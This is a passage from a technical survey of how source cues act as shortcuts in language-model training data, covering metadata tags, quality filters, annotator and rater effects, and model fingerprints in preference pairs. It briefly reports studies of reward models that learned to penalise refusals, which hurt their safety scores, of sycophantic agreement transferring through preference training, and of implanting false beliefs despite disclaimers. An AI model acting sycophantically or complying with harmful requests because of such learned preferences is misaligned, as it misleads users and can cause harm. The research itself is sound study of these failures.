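Mansour and Heckel acknowledge that dataset classification breaks down when two datasets mix the same sources in different proportions. Suppose one dataset is 60 percent forum posts and 40 percent news, and the other is the reverse. A classifier that never mistakes a forum post for a news article still can't identify the right dataset more than 60 percent of the time, because both datasets contain both kinds of text. The score can therefore be low even when the sources are perfectly recognisable. It is safer to record the website and the extractor for each page and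 run the source classifier on those as well.

### Why a language model infers the source

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. There is no separate label for a shortcut to predict, but knowing the source still helps. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why with a training set that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit:

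$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_{\text{source}} p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far, source}) \; p(\text{source} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The last factor is how likely the model considers each source. Suppose a certain word comes next 20 percent of the time on Wikipedia and 2 percent of the time on Reddit. A model that considers the two sites equally likely gives the word a probability of 11 percent, which rises to 20 percent once it identifies the site as Wikipedia. Identifying the site early improves predictions over the rest of a Wikipedia page, so training rewards the model for using layout, vocabulary and tone to do so.

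The style of a source is part of what the model has to predict, so learning it is not in itself a shortcut. The model takes a shortcut if it also uses style to decide what is true.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes how pretraining can teach a model to track truth. If a text that contains one false statement is likely to contain another, the model predicts the second statement better by inferring from the first whether the text is truthful. The paper demonstrates this on artificial data, because truth in natural text correlates with style, topic and how often a claim appears.

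*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models track what is true or what sounds true. The prompt contained obviously true or false examples, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were surprising truths and common misconceptions. Models switched back and forth between the two behaviors as pretraining went on, so more training did not steadily solve the problem.

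### Tags that mark useful text

Natural text mixes many cues, so several researchers have added an explicit source tag and measured its effect. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) did this with invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models*. One eighth of the training text described a limited group of people, and the model saw each fact about them 100 times. The rest was junk text about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. The junk text reduced the amount of knowledge the model stored about the first group by a factor of 20.

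Putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two, even though nobody had told the model what the token meant. When each useful fact appeared 300 times in training, the token eliminated what was otherwise a threefold loss from the junk.

The cue clearly helped here, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding domain names such as wikipedia.org to real training text for the same reason. But their setting was unusually favourable. The useful and useless biographies had the same form, so a model had little besides the tag to tell them apart, and the tag separated them perfectly, whereas few websites are entirely useful or entirely junk.

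### Learning which source to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a source's past reliability affects what a model later learns from it. They fine-tuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with made-up aliases. Other training examples defined the aliases, for example by stating that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and those with the second never did.

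In a second round, the model saw new definitions with no questions to check them against. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the first tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It was larger when the tags had been more reliable in the first round, and among Pythia models of different sizes, it became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

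A learned reputation like this helps as long as it stays accurate. In the second round, the definitions with the distrusted tag were now correct, but the model still learned less from them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a version in which the first-round tags were usually, but not always, accurate. When the tags were reliable enough, the model absorbed false definitions with the trusted tag more than true ones with the distrusted tag.

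One result remains unexplained. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the trusted tag. The model may have learned to discount the bad source more than to trust the good one, but when the researchers combined both rounds into one, it did better with the trusted tag than with the new one.

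### Web addresses as tags

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source tags on real web text. Their method, MeCo, puts the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training and leaves it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten benchmarks. Ordinary training averaged 55.7 percent with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7 percent.

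Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit comes from marking which documents belong together, not from the name's meaning. The final stretch of training without tags was essential, because a model that always saw the domain name in training averaged only 50.3 when tested without it.

One can also test the tag's effect by changing only the tag and comparing the model's scores. On a test of everyday knowledge, with no example questions in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content.

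Later tests had more mixed results. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) used artificial texts generated from a set of grammars. Five two-way choices determined each text's grammar, and tags on half the training texts revealed some or all of those choices. The table shows how often models completed a text grammatically when tested without tags.

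| Tokens in the prompt | No tags in training | Tags for three of the five choices | Tags for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

Tags helped a little with longer prompts but did great harm with very short ones. After five tokens, linear probes could recover almost no information about the grammar from the activations of models trained with three or more tags. Models that are often given the source in a tag seem to learn less about inferring it from a few words, which may explain the harm.

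In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) saw a milder version of this on real text. Their model trained with full web addresses beat the standard one by 1.1 points when the prompt contained five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points without any. Quality and topic tags did not help. They mixed in untagged documents throughout training and could not reproduce the benefit of MeCo's schedule, possibly because they used different data and evaluation software. In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that sufficiently fine-grained quality and topic tags did help. Combining an address with a fine-grained quality score added nothing in the end.

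Developers have since used this practice with large models. The *Step 3.5 Flash* report (2026) describes starting each pretraining document with a line that gives its type, language, domain and source.

### Warnings that models ignore

A model can recognise a sign of unreliability without using it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents about invented facts, with clear disclaimers that the documents were false. The models recognised the disclaimers when asked, but mostly came to believe the facts anyway. The disclaimers weakened belief only in the most outlandish facts. Krasheninnikov's tags may have worked better because they helped the model answer other training questions, whereas believing a disclaimer need not improve any prediction.

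Training can make a model believe something only when a tag is present, but this effect is easily lost. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), each training document followed a tag stating the fact the document was about. With a low learning rate, which limits how much each training step changes the model, the model believed a false fact only when the tag was present. At two higher rates, it also believed the fact without the tag.

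Telling a model how reliable a source is does not dependably control how much that source influences its answers. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with another predictor's answer. Both moved towards that answer even when the prompt described the predictor as right 0 percent of the time.

### Quality filters that select for style

The clearest case of a source standing in for quality is in the filters that decide what enters the training data. A common kind of filter learns to tell a small reference collection, such as Wikipedia or good answers from a forum, from ordinary crawled pages. It then keeps the pages that look most like the reference. This is a source classifier under another name. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score of an ideal filter as

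$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x) + p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

where each p is the probability of the page x in that collection. Anything more common in the reference than in the crawl raises the score. If 40 percent of reference documents have a certain layout and only 2 percent of crawled pages do, the layout alone gives a page a score of 0.95.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on the pages that such filters scored highest. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose as they made the filter stricter, but with most reference collections, the models eventually got worse at predicting the reference text itself. Pages score higher for being unlike the average crawled page, so the filter mainly removes the worst of the crawl.

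They also ran a stricter test of whether the filter measures quality. Clean text is easier to learn from, so a model trained on the cleaner of two sets should do better than one trained on the other, even on the dirtier text. This held when they mixed clean documents with deliberately damaged ones, but not for the filter's rankings. They conclude that the filter measures something closer to similarity of style or subject than to quality.

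The tool used to extract text from web pages can also inflate a filter's test score. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes how the developers of an Arabic model chose a test set for their filters. One filter had been trained on low-quality examples that were all extracted with resiliparse. The developers kept resiliparse text out of the test set because its consistent format could have made the filter look better than it was.

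Other filters learn from a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three of these by comparing the scores of 100,000 web pages before and after a language model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia. The model was instructed to keep the information and change only the presentation. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score from the FineWeb-Edu filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two rose by about 0.4. Depending on the filter, 5 to 7 percent of pages went from a score of two or lower to passing the usual threshold of three. With the FineWeb-Edu filter, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas they checked.

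The rewriting may have made some pages clearer, which can make them more educational. Rewriting the same pages in a different but equally clear style would have separated the effect of clarity from the effect of style. Part of the problem comes from the ratings used to train the filters. Human raters scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a language model similar to the one that had supplied those ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked the 100 pages from those whose scores changed most, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

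Anyone building a filter can run an easier paired edit by putting the same pages through two extractors and comparing the scores, after setting aside pages where one extractor lost a table or left in a menu. A held-out-source test is just as easy. For example, *TRACE* (2025), which presents a model that rates the reliability of articles, puts all the articles from each website in the same data split.

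## Checking the people who write and rate the data

Annotators who write text for a dataset need different checks from those who judge text that someone else wrote. A worker who writes a question leaves habits of phrasing in the model's input. A rater who only picks the better of two answers adds no text to that input, so a model can learn the rater's habits only indirectly.

### Annotators who write examples

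A few workers often write most of a crowdsourced dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied the effect in MultiNLI, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, three datasets that came with annotator identifiers. The last two consist of multiple-choice questions, which workers wrote from science facts for OpenBookQA and to connect everyday concepts for CommonsenseQA. One worker wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA.

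They trained BERT on each dataset twice, once on the ordinary input and once with the annotator's identifier added. They also tested it on examples from annotators whose work was not in the training data.

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier | Change on unseen annotators, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
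| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The identifier raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the rise on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. An identifier can help if, for instance, one worker tends to make the correct option the most detailed. The gain reflects only what BERT had not already inferred from the text, so a small gain does not mean annotators' habits are harmless.

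Geva and colleagues trained BERT to predict which of a dataset's five most productive annotators had written an example, or whether someone else had. They calculated an F1 score for each annotator, which is high only if the classifier finds most of that person's examples and rarely attributes other people's examples to them. BERT recognised the CommonsenseQA annotators well, with scores from 0.76 to 0.91. The score was 0.8 for the top OpenBookQA annotator and below 0.5 for all those in MultiNLI.

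The last column of the table comes from a held-out-source test. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues picked five groups of five less productive annotators. For each group, they trained a model on everyone else's questions, tested it on the group's questions, and compared its accuracy with that from a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups. The direction of the drop is clear, but its size is uncertain because each group had written only about 44 to 131 questions. The CommonsenseQA results varied so much between training runs that they are weak evidence for or against a drop.

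A model may score lower on examples from unseen annotators because those people wrote harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out each of the most productive annotators in turn, then moved 10 to 30 percent of that person's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size the same. If the questions were only harder, training on a few of them should help little. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points. On MultiNLI it barely changed, which suggests that annotators there differed mostly in how hard their examples were. MultiNLI is far larger, and no annotator wrote more than a tenth of it.

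This control accounts for difficulty but not subject matter. One person's questions may share topics as well as phrasing, and the model would learn both from a few of them in the training set.

### Keeping annotators in separate splits

Geva and colleagues recommend that no annotator contribute to both the training set and the test set. This means putting all of an annotator's examples in the same set instead of splitting the examples at random. One prolific annotator can dominate a test set, so it helps to repeat the test with different annotators held out and to report each score next to one from a random split of the same size.

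An annotator-disjoint split only exposes habits that differ between people. Many SNLI workers, for instance, often used "nobody" or "never" to contradict a premise. A new group of workers with the same instructions would probably do the same, so the shortcut would keep working on their examples. Finding habits that most annotators share still requires partial-input tests.

Preference datasets also contain annotators' writing, since raters often write the prompts and some explain their choices. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise annotators from their labels and explanations, and found the signal much more reliable across several annotations by one person than in a single one. A source classifier that fails on single examples may therefore succeed when given several from the same person.

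### Raters who only compare answers

A standard reward model has no input for the rater's identity. If raters get their prompts at random, the prompt doesn't indicate the rater either, so the model can do no better than predict the average choice. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) compare this to inventing a single user whose preferences are the average of everyone's. If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent the other, always giving the first answer disappoints the 49 percent.

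The model can still learn one group's habits. If that group supplies most of the ratings, the average will be close to its taste. The model can also learn those habits when different raters handle different kinds of prompts, because the prompt then indicates who the rater probably was. This happens when a developer sends medical questions to doctors and everything else to crowd workers, or merges two datasets that different people rated.

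Suppose each pair has one answer with a joke and one without. Group A prefers the answer with the joke in 70 percent of pairs, and group B prefers it in 30 percent. The Bradley-Terry model converts each percentage into a difference in score between the two answers.

| Ratings the model cannot tell apart | Joke preferred | Score lead for the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Groups A and B in equal numbers | 50% | 0 |
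| 80% from A, 20% from B | 62% | +0.49 |
| Group A only | 70% | +0.85 |
| Group B only | 30% | −0.85 |

With equal groups and randomly assigned prompts, the model learns to give jokes no weight and predicts 50 percent of the choices correctly. Suppose instead that group A rated answers to prompts in casual lower-case English and group B rated answers to formal ones. Prompt style cannot favour either answer by itself, because both answers have the same prompt, but it can change how many points a joke is worth. The model learns to add 0.85 points for a joke after casual prompts and subtract 0.85 after formal ones. It then predicts 70 percent of the choices correctly, and a test on a random split will show an improvement of 20 percentage points.

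New users may not fit the pattern. If someone with group B's taste writes casually, the model scores the joke higher and is right only 30 percent of the time. If writing style is unrelated to taste among new users, and half of them have each taste, the model is right half the time, no better than the indifferent one, but it still predicts a 70 percent chance that users will prefer the answer it scores higher. A language model trained on these scores would tell jokes to users who write in lower case, whatever their taste.

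However, people who write casually may really like jokes more, or jokes may suit casual questions whoever is reading. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations, because each group rated only prompts in its own style. Having both groups rate the same pairs would distinguish them. If the groups still disagree, the difference comes from the raters, and if they agree, it comes from the prompts.

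### What held-out raters and mixed datasets show

The best-known test on unseen raters comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rate data. The researchers divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out. The models predicted the choices of held-out raters with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for raters in the training set.

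The 2.8-point gap is small, and even the lower score is close to the 72.6 percent rate at which the raters agreed with each other. These reward models evidently learned mostly what the raters had in common. But the contractors had passed the same screening test, followed the same detailed instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room, so this result is a weak guide to how a reward model would do on raters from another company or country. The researchers also hired unscreened people from the same vendors, and these raters too preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3.

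Differences between whole datasets are much larger. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for the preferences in seven feedback datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert both answers in each pair to embeddings and subtract one from the other. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using about four of 32 learned features.
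2. Have a language model examine pairs where a feature is strong and describe it in words, such as "uses emojis". Keep only descriptions that also match new pairs.
3. Measure how much each feature changes an answer's predicted chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

On average, these features captured 67 percent of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. Adding the prompt to the embeddings did not help predict the choices. Movva and colleagues suggest that the answers often reveal what the prompt asked for. If so, a reward model could pick up clues about the raters from the answers as well as from the prompt.

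To compare datasets, they had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs of answers from each. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. LMArena's users strongly preferred an informal tone, but PRISM's raters, who discussed contentious topics, disliked it, and this was the largest effect in PRISM. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning on LMArena by 31 points, while complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF.

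Movva and colleagues warn that developers who mix such datasets may be training on contradictory signals. The joke example suggests that if the datasets' prompts look different, a reward model can learn a separate rule for each dataset instead of averaging the contradictions away.

The datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so we shouldn't attribute every difference between them to the people involved. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model might still learn to penalise the subject where it is relevant.

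They also showed that a reward model learns one of these preferences, the one against refusals. A model trained on LMArena chose the right answer for only 8.9 percent of the safety prompts in RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25 percent. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 training pairs where the feature for refusals was strongest, and retrained the model. It scored 46.2 percent on safety, and its accuracy on other subjects stayed about the same. Only the labels had changed, so the votes against refusals must have caused much of the poor safety score.

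### Whether a reward model can recognise a rater

None of these results shows that a reward model identifies who rated a pair. Geva and colleagues recognised people from text those people had written. The InstructGPT gap could arise if the model learned some raters' tastes without distinguishing between raters, and the LMArena result concerns a preference that many users shared.

In one experiment, however, a reward model apparently did not keep information about how its raters differed. Barreto and colleagues created synthetic raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. They trained an ordinary reward model on the ratings without rater identifiers, then refitted its last layer to each new user's choices. Refitting did not improve its predictions of those choices. But the raters' preferences were drawn at random, with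 no planned link to the prompts, so learning them separately would have helped the model little in training.

A direct test would need rater identifiers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the datasets open to researchers do not reliably include them. With identifiers, one could train a source classifier to predict the rater from the prompt and the two answers, without the rater's choice. A score at chance would make the indirect route unlikely, while a high score would show only that it is possible.

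### Noise, bias or disagreement

What to do about rater differences depends on whether each pair has a correct label that some raters miss.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) treats differences among ordinary users' ratings as noise. It has users compare a stronger model with a weaker one and estimates how attentive each user is from their past choices. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often, while careless users choose each equally often. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would look careless by this measure.

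Random mistakes mostly cancel out when many people rate, but mistakes that lean in one direction do not. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) found such leanings in labels for Wikipedia comments. On comments that both groups had judged, native English speakers marked 16.9 percent as toxic and non-native speakers 11.8 percent. Women marked 16.4 percent and men 12.1 percent. Liu and colleagues call this bias and built a model to correct it. The model assumes that each comment has one true label, and estimates how often members of each group recognise toxic and harmless comments correctly. But native speakers may notice insults that others miss, or they may have a lower threshold for calling something toxic, which would not be a difference in accuracy.

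Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters' working conditions could also cause a shared bias. For example, people who spend weeks on distressing material might begin to reward unusually comforting answers. If many raters do this at once, averaging their ratings will not remove the effect. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no results.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreement between raters is legitimate. They used two datasets in which several people had rated every pair of answers. Leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 of the disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

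| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers identified the causes of disagreement by their own interpretation, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Still, taste in length and layout explains far more of the disagreement between raters than factual errors do. Standard reward models hardly reflect this disagreement. In one that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2's averaged scores, the gap between the two answers' scores averaged 1.57 points where raters agreed and 1.22 points where they were split.

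In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether raters always have a preference to report. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts are, the researchers found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 17 percent of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points.

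The same paper reports that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. The figure comes from a simulation on PluriHarms in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from only the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and panels drawn from only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how they got 18.6 percent from these counts.

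The simulation uses ratings of prompts and involves no pairs of answers or reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model. Their measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It divides the variance of a person's scores within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected if that person's scores were grouped at random. Prompts on one theme can vary greatly in harmfulness, so a rater who draws fine distinctions may look inconsistent, while one who gives every prompt on the theme 100 looks perfectly consistent. This could partly explain why the consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher.

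Repeating items separates noise from taste more cleanly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8 percent of their items twice, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. On a task of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Raters who contradict themselves add noise. Those who repeat their choices but disagree with others may have different tastes or read the instructions differently, for example by taking "helpful" to mean informative when others take it to mean comforting. Asking them is the simplest way to find out which.

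### Reward models that represent raters

If the disagreement is legitimate, the model can take the rater's identity as an input. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to do this. The simplest puts an identifier in front of the prompt. Another trains a separate reward model for each rater, which needs a lot of data from each. A third learns a list of numbers for each rater alongside a shared model.

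Barreto and colleagues use a version of the shared approach that makes the raters' differences explicit:

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_i w_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here each φ measures a feature of the answer y to prompt x, and each w is the weight rater h gives that feature. In the joke example, one feature would detect jokes, with a weight of +0.85 for group A and −0.85 for group B. Training fits the features and every rater's weights together, using ratings labeled with rater identifiers. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting, which took about 30 comparisons in experiments with synthetic raters.

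They also worked out how many raters such a model needs. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the bound on the gap between training error and error on new people shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

where the two variances describe how much the error varies within one person's comparisons and between people. More comparisons per person reduce only the first term. Suppose the variances are equal and the budget is 10,000 comparisons. With 1,000 people making 10 comparisons each, this expression is about a tenth of what it is with 10 people making 1,000 each. Many raters doing a little work each are therefore better for generalising to new people, although they leave less data for checking any one of them.

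So far, the gains have been larger with synthetic raters than with real ones. Dong and colleagues found differences of up to 36 percent between methods on artificial data with strong disagreement. On summaries rated by five real people, nearly all the methods, including an ordinary reward model, performed about equally. Those five usually agreed with the majority, so there was little to gain. Movva and colleagues found more variation in Community Alignment, where they estimated that 18 percent of raters preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, while most raters strongly preferred lists. Fitting that one preference to each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved the AUC on their other choices by about 1 percent.

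Fitting a reward model to individual tastes can also make it worse at other tasks. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning. After they adapted it to individual synthetic users, its scores in those two areas fell by up to 20 percent. Movva and colleagues suggest limiting personalisation to harmless features such as layout.

Zhang and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no identifiers when the model is used. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, so it can represent disagreement among raters. It distinguished pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on better than standard models did, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

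Rater identifiers cannot repair a dataset in which each group rated only its own kind of prompt. If group A never saw a formal prompt, the data don't show whether group A likes jokes in responses to formal prompts. Developers can avoid this during collection by having every group rate some of the same pairs.

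## Checking preference pairs written by different models

The text in a reward model's input comes partly from the models that wrote the answers, but not from raters who only compared them. If one model wrote most of the chosen answers and another wrote most of the rejected ones, any feature that distinguishes the two models' writing also predicts the label.

### How recognisable a generator is

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 the same prompts and trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the right model for 97.1 percent of new answers. They then altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

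| What the classifier received | Accuracy (guessing scores 20) |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 97.1% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is enough to identify which model wrote most answers. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude more often used "according to" and "based on". Paraphrasing or translating the answers replaces many of those words but lowers accuracy by only about 6 points, so the answers must also differ in content. Some of these differences are substantive, such as how much detail an answer gives, and a rater may have good reason to reward them.

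Formatting instructions do not remove the traces that identify a model. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller open models for plain text without lists or bold type, a classifier's accuracy at identifying which model wrote a response fell only from 96.3 to 91.4 percent.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart. The classifier scored 59.8 percent on four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues studied such cases in more detail in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), using simpler classifiers and only 799 prompts. Their classifier identified which of eight model families had written an answer 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. It still scored 55.9 percent after a language model had paraphrased every answer and software had removed the formatting, punctuation, capitals, and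 opening and closing words.

The classifier told pairs of Llama models apart with 61 to 72 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. Modarres and colleagues also tested three distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger "teacher". The classifier distinguished them from their teachers 75, 78 and 99.6 percent of the time, so distillation does not guarantee that a model will write like its teacher.

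How often the classifier recognises the family also depends on the prompt. On a new collection of prompts, it recognised the family in 85 to 95 percent of explanations, pieces of advice and creative texts, but in only 36 percent of rewriting tasks, where the prompt determines most of the content.

Even generators with the same design and training data differ slightly. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models that differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the order of the training data. A classifier correctly identified which model had written a text 46 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

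### When the author is the label

For most large preference datasets, a pool of models writes the answers and a language model judges them. Judging is expensive, and cost about $10,000 for Tülu 3, an openly documented chatbot. A common way to avoid this cost is to have a stronger model write every chosen answer and a weaker model write every rejected one. Developers who do this assume that the stronger model's answer is better and never compare the two.

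This makes authorship identical to the label, so the source-only baseline scores 100 percent, as with the hospitals that supplied only tumours or only healthy tissue. With no exceptions in the data, a model cannot learn that the label is meant to capture something other than authorship.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, give the score that best explains such labels. If model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, it is

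$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

where each p is the probability that the model would write answer y to prompt x. An ideal source classifier for the two models would calculate the same ratio. Suppose C opens 20 percent of its answers with "Certainly" and R opens 2 percent that way. The opening alone then adds log 10, or 2.3 points, to an answer's score, when a lead of two points already means an 88 percent chance of winning.

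Real quality also affects this ratio. If C solves more maths problems than R, a correct solution raises the score too. The labels don't favour either kind of evidence, so which one a model learns first depends on which is easier to extract.

### How much one habit reveals

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derived a formula for how well a single feature predicts the label. Take bold text, and let p_c be the share of chosen answers that contain it and p_r the share of rejected answers. A simple rule picks the answer with bold text and guesses when both answers have it or neither does. Its accuracy is

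$$\text{Acc} = P(\text{only chosen}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{both or neither})$$

The three probabilities "only chosen", "only rejected" and "both or neither" add up to 1. Substituting for the last one gives

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[P(\text{only chosen}) - P(\text{only rejected})\big]$$

Pairs in which both answers have bold text count equally towards p_c and p_r, so the difference in brackets is p_c − p_r. If rejected answers have bold text more often, the rule can pick the answer without it, which accounts for the absolute value in the final formula:

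$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the stronger model uses bold text in 80 percent of its answers and the weaker one in 30 percent. If the two models decide independently, the pairs divide like this:

| | Rejected answer has bold text | Rejected answer has none |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer has bold text | 24% | 56% |
| Chosen answer has none | 6% | 14% |

The rule is right in the 56 percent of pairs where only the chosen answer has bold text, and in half of the 38 percent that tie, so its accuracy is 0.75. Curci and colleagues' proof assumes that bold text in one answer is independent of bold text in the other, but the formula holds without that assumption because pairs where both answers have bold text cancel out. This is useful in practice because both models answer the same prompt, and some prompts make bold text more likely from any model.

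The gap is a property of the two models, so collecting more pairs from them doesn't shrink it. A small gap across the whole dataset can also hide large gaps within particular kinds of prompt. Suppose half the prompts are about maths and half about code. In maths, the stronger model uses headings in 80 percent of answers and the weaker one in 20 percent, a gap of +0.6. In code the habits are reversed, and the gap is −0.6. Across the whole dataset both models use headings half the time, so the formula gives 0.5, no better than guessing, even though it gives 0.8 within each subject. A reward model can learn to reward headings in maths and penalise them in code, as with jokes after casual and formal prompts. The shares therefore have to be compared within each kind of prompt.

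### What a pool of generators changes

With many generators, the gap in the formula becomes an average over all pairs. In the bold-text example, if one model, A, always writes the chosen answer and the other, B, always writes the rejected one, bold text predicts the label with an accuracy of 0.75. Suppose instead that a judge prefers A's answer in 60 percent of pairs and B's in 40 percent, and that bold text does not influence the judge. The gap is then +0.5 in 60 percent of pairs and −0.5 in the rest, so it averages 0.1 and the accuracy falls to 0.55.

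The improvement comes more from having each model write both chosen and rejected answers than from the number of models. If ten strong models write all the chosen answers and ten weak ones write all the rejected answers, a habit that the strong models share still predicts which answer was chosen just as well.

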